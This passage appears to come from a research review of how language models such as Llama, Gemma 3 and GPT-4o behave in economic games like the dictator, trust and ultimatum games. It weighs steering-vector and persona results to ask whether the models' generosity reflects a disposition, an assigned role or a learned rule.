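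The researchers combined the 655 features into a steering vector and added it while Llama answered a prompt with no persona. Positive steering raised gifts, and negative steering lowered them. The vector had the same effect in games the researchers had not used to build it. In the trust game, Llama sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent under positive steering and 2.8 percent under negative steering. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game moved the same way.

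The smallest offer that Llama would accept as a responder also rose under positive steering. This doesn't fit altruism, since an altruist has less reason to reject an offer. The rise in both gifts and minimum accepted offers looks more like stronger guilt and envy, or a stronger norm of equal division.

An even simpler possibility is that steering just pushes Llama toward larger numbers. Every game asked for a single number, and a larger one always meant a more generous or fairer choice. The researchers checked this with three short puzzles that also have numerical answers, and steering hardly changed Llama's answers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and if Llama is nearly certain of it, a mild push toward larger numbers would have no visible effect. Asking Llama how much of the money it would keep would be a better check, since real generosity would then lower the number.

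Steering also doesn't give Llama a consistent set of parameters. A dictator who gives nearly half has a β of about 0.5 or more. Such a player should send at least $25 of $100 in the trust game even if it expects nothing back, because each dollar sent costs it $1 and narrows its lead by $4. Llama sent $16.40 before steering. The vector moves both choices in the same direction, but they were already inconsistent with each other.

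### Disposition, role or rule

Control vectors provide evidence that models do more than repeat a rule from the literature. Cook and colleagues built theirs from a story about currency trading, in which the models offered little and drew less on research about dictator games. The vectors still changed offers in the plain game, so those offers depend at least partly on something the plain game shares with the trading story. A persona that never mentioned money was also enough to raise Gemma 3's offers from zero, which could otherwise have been a repeated textbook answer.

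A learned rule can be mistaken for a social preference. Lu and colleagues' selfish copy learned from its 400 training examples to cooperate whenever it moved first, and this habit produced an estimated Kantian weight of 0.17. A habit learned from published experiments would affect the estimate in the same way. Researchers can detect such a habit by using payoffs for which the rule and the utility function predict different choices, such as a dictator game in which each dollar given up becomes $4 for the other player.

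The strongest evidence for the role reading is that a single word cut Llama's giving by more than half, and that estimated altruism went from 0.05 to 0.93 with the instructions Abels and colleagues wrote. On this reading, an estimate from a prompt without instructions describes the role a model takes when nobody assigns one, and Llama's default is close to its generous role. But most models barely changed their offers across Cook and colleagues' 60 personas, and GPT-4o kept cooperating when its instructions described it as selfish. A prompt apparently has to name the relevant value, and even then some models don't follow it.

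A lasting disposition would explain that resistance, and also why the estimates miss their targets in the direction of the models' uninstructed behavior. But the estimates lean toward the environment in elicitation and toward money in the common-pool dilemma. If these leanings are dispositions, they are specific to the kind of task, and a single set of preference weights can't describe them.

The steering results suggest that a model's default disposition and the roles assigned to it may depend on some of the same internal features. The vector came from the difference between being told to be generous and being told to be selfish, but it also changed Llama's choices when the prompt assigned neither role. Researchers could compare the default with an assigned role by measuring how much steering each needs to shift by the same amount. Gemma 3 needed extreme steering to leave its default of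 giving nothing, although a description of a fictional person was enough to change it.
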